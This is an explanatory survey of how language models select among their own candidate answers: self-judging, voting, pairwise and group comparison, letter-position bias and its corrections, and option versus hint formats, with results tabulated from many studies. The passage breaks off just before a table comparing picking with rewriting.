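Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions several times. On 60 questions all of its answers are right, on 20 all are wrong, and on the other 20 half are right. Picking one answer per question at random gets 70 questions right on average, while picking perfectly gets 80. The model's judgement matters only on the 20 mixed questions. If it picks a right answer on 15 of them, it scores 75, which is only 5 more than random picking but half of the largest possible gain.

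Researchers call the perfect chooser's score pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of N samples is right. Taking more samples raises pass@N but doesn't ensure that the model selects a right answer, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes. The possible gain from better selection is large even for recent models. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for agents, a perfect choice among five attempts would add 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1, according to *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026).

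To close that gap, a judge has to distinguish better from worse answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains why a judge can seem good and still fail at this. Its scores may track quality across a whole test because it gives high scores on easy questions, yet it may give all four answers to one question the same score. The pick is then effectively random, and in the paper's example its expected quality is 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best of the four answers.

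### Ways of choosing

The four samples for the pencil problem ended in 60, 70, 60 and 36. The simplest method of choosing among them is to have the model score each one separately and return the highest-scoring answer. If the scores are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, this method returns 70, which is wrong.

A weighted vote adds up the scores for each final answer. Here the answer 60 gets a total of 1.5 and 70 gets 0.9, so the vote returns 60. In mathematics tests with a separately trained checker, Buvanesh and colleagues found that a weighted vote worked better than taking the answer with the highest individual score.

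Backward checking scores a candidate answer by working the problem in reverse. The model gets the candidate answer and the question with one number hidden, and solves for that number. If the candidate is 70, then 40 pencils minus the hidden number plus 36 must equal 70, so the hidden number is 6. The number in the question is 16, so 70 fails. A candidate of 60 gives 16 and passes. Weng and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2023, and *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improved accuracy on arithmetic and common-sense questions. The check can miss a misreading of the question. The chain that gave 36 as its answer added only one box of 12 pencils instead of all 36, and a model that makes the same mistake in reverse will recover 16 and accept the answer.

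The model can also compare candidates in pairs. Four candidates make 6 pairs, but 16 make 120, so most methods compare only some of them. Or the model can read all the candidates in one prompt and pick from the list, which takes a single call but makes the prompt long. (The labels and order of the candidates can influence the choice, a problem that the next section covers.)

### Picking the best of four answers

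Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared choosing with generating by using the same candidates for both. Each model answered a question four times at a temperature of 0.7. The generation score is the score of one of those four answers taken at random. The model then read all four and named the best, and the score of that answer is its discrimination score. The result is the difference between the two averages:

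DG-DIFF = discrimination score − generation score

Because both scores come from the same pool, they have the same upper and lower limits. The experiment covered 14 models and four test sets: GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, and MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions. The table shows percent accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | GSM8K: random | GSM8K: chosen | TriviaQA: random | TriviaQA: chosen |
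|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 | 8.6 | 37.1 | 20.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 77.7 | 78.8 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.3 | 76.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.6 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 80.1 |

Averaged over all the models, choosing was 0.76 points worse than a random pick on GSM8K and 0.99 points worse on TriviaQA. Without LLaMA-2 7B, the TriviaQA average would be slightly better than a random pick. That model failed to name a valid option for about a quarter of the questions, and Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of its worst candidate each time. So its 17-point drop reflects trouble with the format as well as poor judgement.

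The paper's main result is that choosing had no statistically significant advantage in 54 of 56 comparisons, though the table contains only 55 because GPT-4-Turbo was not tested on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades. The two exceptions were LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5-Turbo on TriviaQA. The main table's caption and one sentence in the text mistakenly give the 54 p-values as below 0.05. The statement of the main result uses the correct direction, in which only p-values below 0.05 count as evidence that choosing is better.

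Some of the p-values also look too high. If LLaMA-3 70B answered all 17,944 TriviaQA questions listed in the paper, its 1.1-point gain means about 197 more right answers. Under the test that Jiang and colleagues describe, a gain of that size can't have a p-value above about 0.07, but the table gives 0.09. The tests may have used fewer questions. More of the gains could therefore be real than the headline suggests, but they would still be small.

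Stronger models tended to do better. LLaMA-3 70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo gained slightly on nearly every test. But the three LLaMA-2 Chat models did worse on GSM8K as they got larger, losing 2.8, 5.5 and 5.9 points. Jiang and colleagues also tried giving these models more worked examples and adding explanations to the examples, but neither reliably improved their choices. Scoring each candidate separately gave similar results to picking from the list.

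Two older models from Google's Flan family behaved differently. Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, and Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 and 4.8. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, but Flan-T5 initially learned by filling in missing passages, and Flan-UL2 by doing a mix of similar tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may favour generating over choosing, but caution that the models' training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

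Another experiment made the wrong candidates easier to spot. For TriviaQA, the researchers replaced each wrong candidate with the right answer to a different question, and for GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. Choosing then beat generating by a wide margin on TriviaQA and improved for every model tested on GSM8K. So the models could follow the instruction to choose, but they had trouble with their own mistakes, which they judge plausible, as Kadavath and colleagues found when models evaluated one answer at a time.

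The experiment's baseline is a random sample, which is much easier to beat than a majority vote, so the results give little evidence of how choosing compares with voting. The low temperature also tends to make the four candidates alike, which leaves fewer questions with both correct and incorrect candidates, where a good choice could help.

### Looking for agreement

A model may be better at recognising which answer its samples agree on than which is right. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put eight candidate answers in one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. The table compares this method's accuracy, in percent, with that of three other ways of getting an answer.

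| Model and questions | Random sample | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 82.9 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 28.0 | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 68.5 | 73.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, MATH | 26.3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 38.1 |

On mathematics, the model's choice was 7 to 12 points better than a random sample but no better than taking the most common final answer, so the method mostly saves the trouble of writing software to extract those answers. It is more useful where good answers rarely share the same wording and software therefore can't easily count them. For database queries, GPT-3.5-Turbo's choice scored 45.5%, compared with 41.9% for a random sample and 45.6% for running all the queries and voting on their results. On TruthfulQA, the share of PaLM 2-L's answers rated truthful rose from 62.9% to 67.7%.

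Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model chose among 16 candidates instead of 8. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting. Like a majority vote, the method fails when most of the samples make the same mistake. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) extends voting to free text without asking a model to judge the candidates. It measures how similar the candidates are, groups them, and returns one from the centre of the largest group.

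A model can also use several chains to write a new answer instead of picking an existing one. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023), the model repeatedly breaks a question into smaller ones and looks up evidence for each, producing a new chain each time. If the question is how many ants would fit into The Shard, a London skyscraper, one chain might contain the building's volume and another the size of an ant. A second prompted model then reads all the chains, collects the useful facts, and writes the final answer. This answer can be right even if no single chain is, which is impossible when a model only chooses among the chains' answers.

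Combining answers can also spread errors. Buvanesh and colleagues tested a method in which a model repeatedly reads small sets of its own solutions and writes improved ones. On one programming problem, the share of solutions that tried to call an unavailable tool grew from 5.8% to 40% over the rounds. When the model scored the solutions after each round and kept only the better half for the next, such solutions almost disappeared, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

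### Two hundred samples and fifty verdicts on each

The clearest wins over a majority vote in this early work come from Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answer each question 200 times and then judge its own answers:

1. The model rewrites a candidate as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and gives a verdict of right or wrong. It does this up to 50 times per candidate, and the candidate's score is the share of favourable verdicts.
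2. If the three best candidates score within 5% of one another but have different final answers, the model compares them in pairs. It finds where two solutions diverge and decides which is right at that point, and it repeats each comparison 100 times.
3. The software returns the candidate that wins the most comparisons, or the one with the highest score if there was no close contest.

The table shows the number of questions answered correctly. The last column, calculated from the paper's percentages, is the number of questions for which at least one of the 200 answers was right. LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions, and the AIME questions come from the 2024 competition.

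| Questions | One answer | Majority vote | Verdicts only | Verdicts and comparisons | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |
| AIME (15) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

On MATH, self-evaluation did slightly worse than a majority vote when it used only the verdicts, and beat it only after adding the comparisons. The three best candidates for a MATH question had an average score of nearly 90%, so their scores differed little. The figures come from a single run, and the AIME result is based on 15 questions.

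A majority vote over more samples would not have produced the same gain. Going from 200 to 1,000 samples left the number of problems solved by voting at 460 on MATH and lowered it from 4 to 3 on AIME. Voting can't pick out a rare correct answer as a judge can, because it converges on the model's most probable answer. One AIME problem was to find the number of triples of whole numbers that satisfy two equations. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the right answer, 601. That solution received 98% favourable verdicts, compared with at most 36% for any solution that answered 1 and 76% for the highest-rated wrong answer, 6.

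Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions with at least one right candidate, the judge's accuracy rose as they added candidates, even though a larger pool contains more wrong answers that could fool it. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to include a right solution with a clear and complete argument, which is easier to check.

Rewriting the solutions helped a little. In a separate test with 20 verdicts per solution, the judge rejected 14% of right MATH solutions and accepted 17% of wrong ones. Without the rewriting step, the rates were 16% and 18%. On 2023 AIME questions, removing the step raised both rates from 7% to 11% or 12%.

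Zhao and colleagues estimate that a full run of this checking uses about 130 million output tokens per question, which cost about $650 at the time. Discarding weak candidates after ten verdicts reduced this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge reduced it to $12. When Flash judged its own answers, it did better than a majority vote among them on three of the four sets and tied on LiveBench reasoning, where both methods solved 84 questions.

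### Comparing candidates in pairs and groups

Later work compares answers from the start, not only to break ties. Singh and colleagues found that when a model rates each solution alone, it often gives most of them the top mark. In one programming problem, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of its 16 programs a score of 10 out of 10, though only 4 were right. The program selected from these scores was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared programs in pairs, it chose one with a faster algorithm.

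In their method, the model reads two solutions and rates both from 1 to 10. A candidate's overall score is its weighted share of wins:

score of candidate *i* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = max(|*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / 9, 0.1)

Here *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the ratings of the two solutions, and *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win by 10 to 1 has a weight of 1, while a win by 6 to 5 has a weight of 0.11. After some initial comparisons, the software mostly pairs candidates with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. For 16 candidates, it makes up to 48 comparisons instead of comparing all 120 pairs.

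On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, comparing answers raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 66.1% with separate ratings to 73.3%. Comparisons also did better when both methods used 64 calls in total for generating and judging. Qwen3-4B then averaged about 33% on programming problems with separate ratings and 45% with comparisons. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed eight fixes for each issue and compared them without running any code. The fixes it chose resolved 33.3% of the issues, against 28.3% with separate ratings and 26.3% for the first fix proposed.

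Buvanesh and colleagues extended comparison from pairs to groups of four. Their software shuffles 128 candidates, divides them into groups, and has the model score each group in one call. It repeats this with new groups and averages each candidate's scores. On competition mathematics and logic puzzles, the best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than with separate scores or the pairwise tournament. On programming problems, all three methods were about equally accurate.

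One example shows how scoring solutions in a group can expose an error that most of the samples share. A problem from HMMT, a mathematics competition, is to find the smallest possible value of *xyz*, given three equations for positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. The right answer is 1/576. Of 128 solutions by gpt-oss-20b, 45 reached it, but 67 gave 576, so a majority vote fails. In the wrong solutions, the model assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, though they only had to be positive. When the model scored one of these wrong solutions alone, it gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave it 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one group, three solutions gave 576 and one gave 1/576. The disagreement led the model to examine the assumption, and it favored 1/576.

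*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) similarly reports that a judge trained for the purpose did better when it processed all the candidates together than when it scored them one by one.

The two studies of frozen models reached different results on which candidates to compare. Singh and colleagues got 76.3% on a set of programming problems when they paired candidates with similar scores and 72.5% when they paired them at random. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave more consistent rankings for the same money, probably because similar candidates are harder to tell apart. On programming, though, pairing similar candidates produced fewer persistent errors.

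### Why more checking stops helping

Even with groups of four, the model's choices levelled off at an average of 14.3 points below a perfect chooser. Buvanesh and colleagues explain this by splitting the judge's errors into two parts. Take one right and one wrong candidate, and let *p* be the chance that a round of scoring puts the wrong one level with or above the right one. Then:

*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)

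The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which measures how much the ranking changes from one round to the next. If *p* is 0.5, each term is 0.25. If *p* is 1, the variance is zero and the squared bias is 1, because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

Averaging scores over more rounds removes random variation but not bias, so *p* falls towards 0 only if the right candidate has the higher average score. If the wrong candidate does, *p* rises towards 1 and more rounds can't correct the error. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough rounds, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking errors. They saw the same pattern in a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose performance when choosing among eight attempts at command-line tasks levelled off about 9 points below that of a perfect chooser.

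### Choosing between unfinished solutions

A model can also judge unfinished answers and drop the weak ones. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, the model proposes several possible next steps, judges how promising each is, and continues from the best. Suppose the numbers in Game of 24 are 1, 2, 5 and 6. Starting with 6 − 5 = 1 leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make 24, so the model can abandon that branch. It can continue instead from 5 − 2 = 3, which leaves 1, 3 and 6, and (1 + 3) × 6 = 24.

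Pruning saves the computation needed to finish poor solutions, but a wrong judgement does more damage here. If the model drops the only branch that leads to the correct answer, no later choice can recover it.

Buvanesh and colleagues used their group scoring to prune partial solutions during generation. After every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, gpt-oss-20b scored its partial solutions and the software dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. On programming problems, this beat the best alternative by 10 points. On AIME problems, which the model already solved well, it did no better than pruning by token probabilities, which requires no extra calls for judging. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points across three sets of problems and two models.

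### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Jiang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both had GPT-3.5-Turbo choose among its own GSM8K answers in a single call. The chosen answers were right 76.4% of the time in the first study and 77.8% in the second, but random samples were right 75.3% and 68.5% of the time, so the gains were 1.1 and 9.3 points. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.7, which makes single answers less accurate and more varied. They also gave the model eight candidates instead of four, and asked for the most consistent answer instead of the best one. The studies may also have used different versions of the model, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

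The amount of reasoning behind each choice matters too. Jiang and colleagues' models chose once, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave thousands of verdicts per question. The extra verdicts are probably why it could pick a single right answer out of 200, although it was also a stronger model than most in the earlier study.

How much a judge can add to a majority vote depends on how many right answers the vote misses. On MATH, the vote found 460 of the 495 right answers that a perfect chooser would have. On LiveBench reasoning, it found only 75 of 137, and self-evaluation added 22.

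The best method also varies with the task. *DIVE* (Xiong, Payani and colleagues, 2026) has a frozen model answer each question under up to ten different sets of written advice. For most tasks, the same model then ranks the candidate answers in a single call, but for HMMT math problems the software takes a majority vote. With GPT-5-nano, going from one set of advice to ten raised accuracy on Calcudoku, a number puzzle, from 36.8% to 84.8%. This gain doesn't show what ranking adds, because the candidates came from different advice, which the researchers had developed using feedback based on the correct answers to other questions.

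Their baselines give a cleaner comparison because they involve no such advice. Each cell shows the percent accuracy of a majority vote, then of Tree of Thoughts.

| Task | GPT-5-nano | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT | 80.1 / 74.3 | 90.1 / 86.7 | 85.0 / 83.5 |
| Sudoku | 86.5 / 92.8 | 93.1 / 95.0 | 70.4 / 85.6 |
| Cryptarithm | 48.9 / 55.1 | 90.0 / 91.2 | 75.2 / 80.3 |
| Calcudoku | 49.1 / 68.4 | 90.3 / 93.1 | 60.1 / 69.8 |
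| Futoshiki | 82.7 / 93.1 | 92.5 / 93.1 | 60.6 / 91.4 |

All three models did better with a majority vote than with Tree of Thoughts on competition mathematics, but did better with Tree of Thoughts on every logic puzzle. This is probably because a wrong entry in a number grid can break a rule immediately, which lets the model reject the branch. But in the HMMT problem about *x*, *y* and *z*, the false assumption led to an answer that satisfied all three equations.

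## Does it matter whether candidates are shown as options or as hints?

A prompt can present a model's candidates as lettered options, where the model has to pick one, or as hints, where it writes its own answer and may use, combine or ignore them. Neither format is clearly better. The format affects which mistakes are possible, but much of the measured difference in accuracy comes from other things that change with it, such as the examples in the prompt or how much the model reasons.

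### What each format rules out

Suppose a model's only candidates for the pencil problem are the two wrong chains that end in 70 and 36. If these are options A and B, the model can't return the correct answer, 60. If they are hints, it can take the 36 new pencils from the first chain and the correct subtraction, 40 − 16 = 24, from the second, and add 36 and 24 to get 60.

Letting the model write a new solution also has a risk, because it can make new mistakes. Even if one of the candidates already has the correct answer, 60, the model could make a mistake in its own solution and answer 62, whereas picking that candidate would return 60.

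The better format therefore depends partly on how often the list contains a right answer. Let *c* be the share of questions where it does. With options, let *s* be the chance that the model picks a right candidate when the list contains one. With hints, let *h* be the chance that the model writes a right answer when the list contains one, and *g* the chance when it doesn't.

accuracy with options = *c*·*s*

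accuracy with hints = *c*·*h* + (1 − *c*)·*g*

Suppose a model picks the right answer 85% of the time when it is among the options. When the candidates are shown as hints instead, the model answers correctly 80% of the time if the list contains a right answer and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If 80% of the lists contain a right answer, options give 68% accuracy and hints 66%. If only 60% do, options give 51% and hints 52%. Hints become more attractive as fewer lists contain a right answer, provided the model can sometimes find a right answer that isn't on the list.

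### TECTON tried both formats

Alazraki and Rei compared the two formats in TECTON, a system that helps Llama 3 8B solve mathematics problems with tools such as addition, logarithms and greatest common divisors. An extra output layer, or head, trained on annotated problems, proposes candidate tools. The head is then switched off, and the unchanged Llama 3 8B judges the candidates, so the judge is not retrained even though training influenced which candidates it sees.

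The system works through a problem line by line:

1. With the head on, the model drafts the next line. Software looks at the five most probable tokens at each position and collects those that stand for a tool.
2. The model fills in the numbers for each tool. Software removes duplicates, runs the rest in Python, and keeps those that run without an error.
3. With the head off, the model gets the candidates as options or as hints.

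For the first line of the pencil problem, the candidates might be 40 − 16 = 24 and 40 + 16 = 56. In the option format, up to four candidates each have a letter, and the system picks the letter the model gives the highest probability. In the hint format, the model continues the solution in its own words and could write a line that uses neither candidate.

Alazraki and Rei collected several tools because the most probable one was often wrong. In a preliminary test on 39 questions, an older Llama model with such a head ranked the right tool first in 77% of cases and among its top five tokens in 87%. Choosing the most common candidate by vote scored over 6 points lower than ToolkenGPT, an earlier system that uses the most probable tool.

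The table shows percent accuracy on six test sets. One FuncQA set has problems that need one operation, and the other has problems that need several. The other four sets are word problems with numbers large enough to make the arithmetic hard without tools. "Correction" adjusts for the model's preference for certain letters. "Examples" are worked solutions that the software retrieves for the hint prompt to show the candidate tools in use. The last row and the sizes of the two FuncQA sets are calculated from the paper's percentages.

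| Test set | Questions | ToolkenGPT | Options | Options, no correction | Hints | Hints, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuncQA, one operation | 60 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 58.3 |
| FuncQA, several | 68 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 13.2 |
| GSM8K-XL | 568 | 48.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 45.8 | 43.5 |
| ASDiv-XL | 360 | 45.3 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| MAWPS-XL | 416 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
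| SVAMP-XL | 270 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| Right answers in total | 1,742 | 931 | 1,021 | 988 | 1,017 | 940 |

Hints scored higher than options on five of the six sets, mostly by very little. They led by two questions on each FuncQA set and on MAWPS-XL, by six on ASDiv-XL and by 12 on SVAMP-XL. Options led by 28 on GSM8K-XL. Overall, options gave four more right answers than hints. Each score comes from a single run, so differences this small are weak evidence that either format is better.

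The retrieved examples account for most of hints' gain over ToolkenGPT. Without them, hints scored below corrected options on five of the six sets and gave only nine more right answers than ToolkenGPT in total. The option prompt did not include retrieved examples because they hadn't helped in validation. Without the examples or the correction, options led on three sets, hints led on two, and they tied on one. So hints' lead in the main results can't be attributed to the format alone.

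### A preference for certain letters

Before the correction, the frozen model in TECTON gave its highest probability to the same letter on most questions. This is selection bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or position rather than its content.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that 20 models favoured some option letters over others. When they gave Llama-30B 1,000 questions with the right answer equally often at A, B, C and D, the model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. On the full set of questions, its accuracy was 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when they moved every right answer to A, and 41.2% when they moved them all to D. GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured C, and its accuracy ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% depending on where the right answers were.

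A model might prefer the letter A (token bias) or whichever option comes first (position bias). The first option is normally labelled A, so Zheng and colleagues separated the two. They measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the four letters, which was 5.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo. When they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, the bias barely changed, at 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the bias fell to 1.0. They conclude that the letters cause most of the bias, although some models, including Llama-30B, still showed a clear preference without them. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so it wasn't a good remedy.

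*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for three models on legal questions, where position mattered more than the letters. If the main cause varies between models and tasks, hints aren't necessarily safe, because they still come in an order even though they have no letters.

### Correcting the probabilities

To measure the letter preference in TECTON, Alazraki and Rei took validation questions and put the candidates in every possible order while the letters stayed in place. Three candidates have 6 orders and four have 24. Each candidate appears equally often at each letter, so the effect of its content averages out. A model with no preference would give each of *n* letters an average probability of 1/*n*. The actual average for letter *i*, written *B*ᵢ, shows how far the model departs from that. The correction removes the difference:

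corrected *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + 1/*n* − *B*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to letter *i* on the current question. Consider an invented case with three candidates:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on this question | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Average over all orders | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Corrected | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The model gives A the highest probability, but this is lower than the average probability it gives A regardless of the candidate's content. It gives B a much higher probability than B's average. The correction therefore changes the choice from A to B. The 1/*n* term is the same for every letter, so it keeps the total at 1 without affecting the choice.

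Zheng and colleagues divide instead. Their method, PriDe, assumes that a letter's observed probability is proportional to the model's preference for the letter times its belief in the option's content, so dividing by the estimated preference recovers the belief. In the invented case, this gives 0.50/0.55 = 0.91 for A, 0.38/0.25 = 1.52 for B and 0.12/0.20 = 0.60 for C, so B again scores highest.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the averages are the same, but the model gives A 0.62, B 0.30 and C 0.08. Subtraction still favours A, which is 0.07 above its average, while B is 0.05 above. Division favours B, because 0.30 is 1.2 times B's average and 0.62 is 1.13 times A's. Subtraction removes a fixed amount on every question, while division compares each probability with the usual level for that letter.

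Both methods save computation by estimating the preference on some questions and reusing it on others. PriDe makes its estimate from about 5% of the test questions, showing each option once at each letter, and doesn't need an answer key. Its estimates carried over reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. In TECTON, the correction added 11 correct answers on the 128 FuncQA questions and 22 on the other 1,614.

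### Does the bias persist in newer models?

Some recent systems still favor an option because of its letter or position. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance. The researchers had it answer each question with the options in three different orders and took a majority vote, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. On a separate development set, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, a gain of only two correct answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes small models that chose the first letter shown about 95% of the time, even when they reasoned first.

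Large reasoning models can be much more stable. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), shuffling the options on 1,037 law school admission test questions changed the accuracy of eight reasoning models by at most 0.8 points. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%. For the two small models in the test, shuffling changed whether the answer was right on 25% to 30% of questions, but gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so Ku attributes the changes to randomness rather than position.

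A model that gets 98% of questions right rarely has to choose between options it rates about equally, and a letter preference matters most in those cases. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence. A model's own candidates can also be close, since each was likely enough for the model to generate. The two small models in Ku's test, which got only 57% and 63% right, are therefore better evidence that reasoning can prevent a systematic preference.

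Asking an ordinary model to reason first may not have that effect. Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias only from 5.5 to 4.5 points. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on questions about economic preferences, which have no right answer. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in three and became larger in the opposite direction in the fourth.

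### Revising with and without options

The format could also affect how a model revises its answer over several rounds. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without answer options. The models then revised their answers for up to five rounds, with their earlier responses in the context. The question writers supplied the options, so this tests a fixed list more than a list of the model's own candidates.

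Rahmani and colleagues report that in free writing, models corrected many errors in the first round or two, then began to drift from the question and replace right answers with wrong ones. When given options, they rarely changed their answers, so they kept right answers but also left wrong ones uncorrected.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which church all Mexicans belong to, a question with a false premise. In free writing, it first answered "the Roman Catholic Church" and corrected itself in the next round. With options, it first chose the equivalent wrong answer, then switched to another wrong option, that 95% of Mexicans are Catholics, and kept it for four rounds before choosing the right one.

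The average results only partly fit this account. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the six models and three prompting methods, calculated from the paper's figures. DisambiguationQA asks what a pronoun refers to, or whether the reference is ambiguous. TinyTruthfulQA is a small subset of TruthfulQA.

| Questions and format | First answer | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
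| DisambiguationQA, free writing | 21.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| DisambiguationQA, options | 36.3 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| TinyTruthfulQA, free writing | 73.5 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| TinyTruthfulQA, options | 57.0 | 59.5 | 61.1 |

Free writing gained one point on DisambiguationQA and then levelled off. On TinyTruthfulQA, where the account also predicts an early gain, free writing lost about two points in the first round, and average accuracy fell with all three prompting methods. Options gained four points there over five rounds. Models were also not always stuck with their first choice. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 53.7% to 67.4% in one round on the TinyTruthfulQA options, but fell back to 55.8% by the fifth round.

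These averages don't rule out more frequent changes in free writing, because corrections and new errors can cancel out. But some of the apparent changes may come from the scoring. For options, software checked whether the model gave the right letter. For free writing, GPT-4o judged the answers on DisambiguationQA, and a specially trained model judged those on TinyTruthfulQA. If a model rewords an answer without changing its meaning, the judge may score it differently, which would look like a correction or a new error. This is less likely when the answer is a letter. Accuracy also can't be safely compared between the formats because they were scored differently, and the test sets appear to contain only 120 and 95 questions.

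Options don't guarantee stable answers either. GPT-3.5 lost about half its accuracy on the multiple-choice CommonSenseQA questions when Huang and colleagues told it to find problems with its answers. Rahmani and colleagues only asked models to review their previous responses, and this milder wording probably explains some of the stability they attribute to the options.

### What a list of options gives away

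Multiple-choice questions can also make a model seem more knowledgeable than it is. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares multiple-choice questions with a method in which a model answers without seeing any options and another model checks whether its answer matches the correct one.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B on difficult MATH problems, where software can reliably check a freely written answer. They measured agreement with that check on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Answer matching scored at least 0.97, even when a model with only 1.7 billion weights did the matching. Multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the check, Qwen2.5-7B picked the right option but got the problem wrong when it had to write the answer itself.

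Presenting the options separately, so that the model had to accept the right one and reject the others, raised agreement to 0.43. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from comparing the options. Chandak and colleagues report that removing the options lowered scores by more than 20% on questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science set, that were specific enough to have one clear answer without them.

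Some lists of options contain clues to the answer that have nothing to do with the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among the ten options would give 10%. Prompting alone, without that training, gave 23%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* points out that changing the order of the options, the usual remedy for position bias, doesn't remove such clues.

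Options can help recent frontier models too. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models short texts about happiness by three people aged 17, 28 and 45. When Claude Fable 5 had to match the texts to the three writers, it matched the 17-year-old's text correctly in 33 of 36 trials. When it had to estimate the writer's age without a list, it guessed within three years or gave a range that included 17 in 26% of trials. The drop partly reflects the harder task, since a model with the list can rule out two ages and has a one-in-three chance even if it guesses. The study used only three texts.

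Question writers nearly always include a right answer among a benchmark's options, but a model's own candidates may all be wrong. Jiang and colleagues also found that a model has more trouble rejecting its own mistakes than more obvious errors. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose well among its own answers.

### Writing a new answer from several candidates

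*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer comparison of picking and writing. A frozen model produced several answers to each question. It then saw three of them and either named the best by number or wrote a new answer with all three as reference. Both methods used the same candidates. The table shows percent accuracy for both methods and for a majority vote over four answers, which took the same number of calls.

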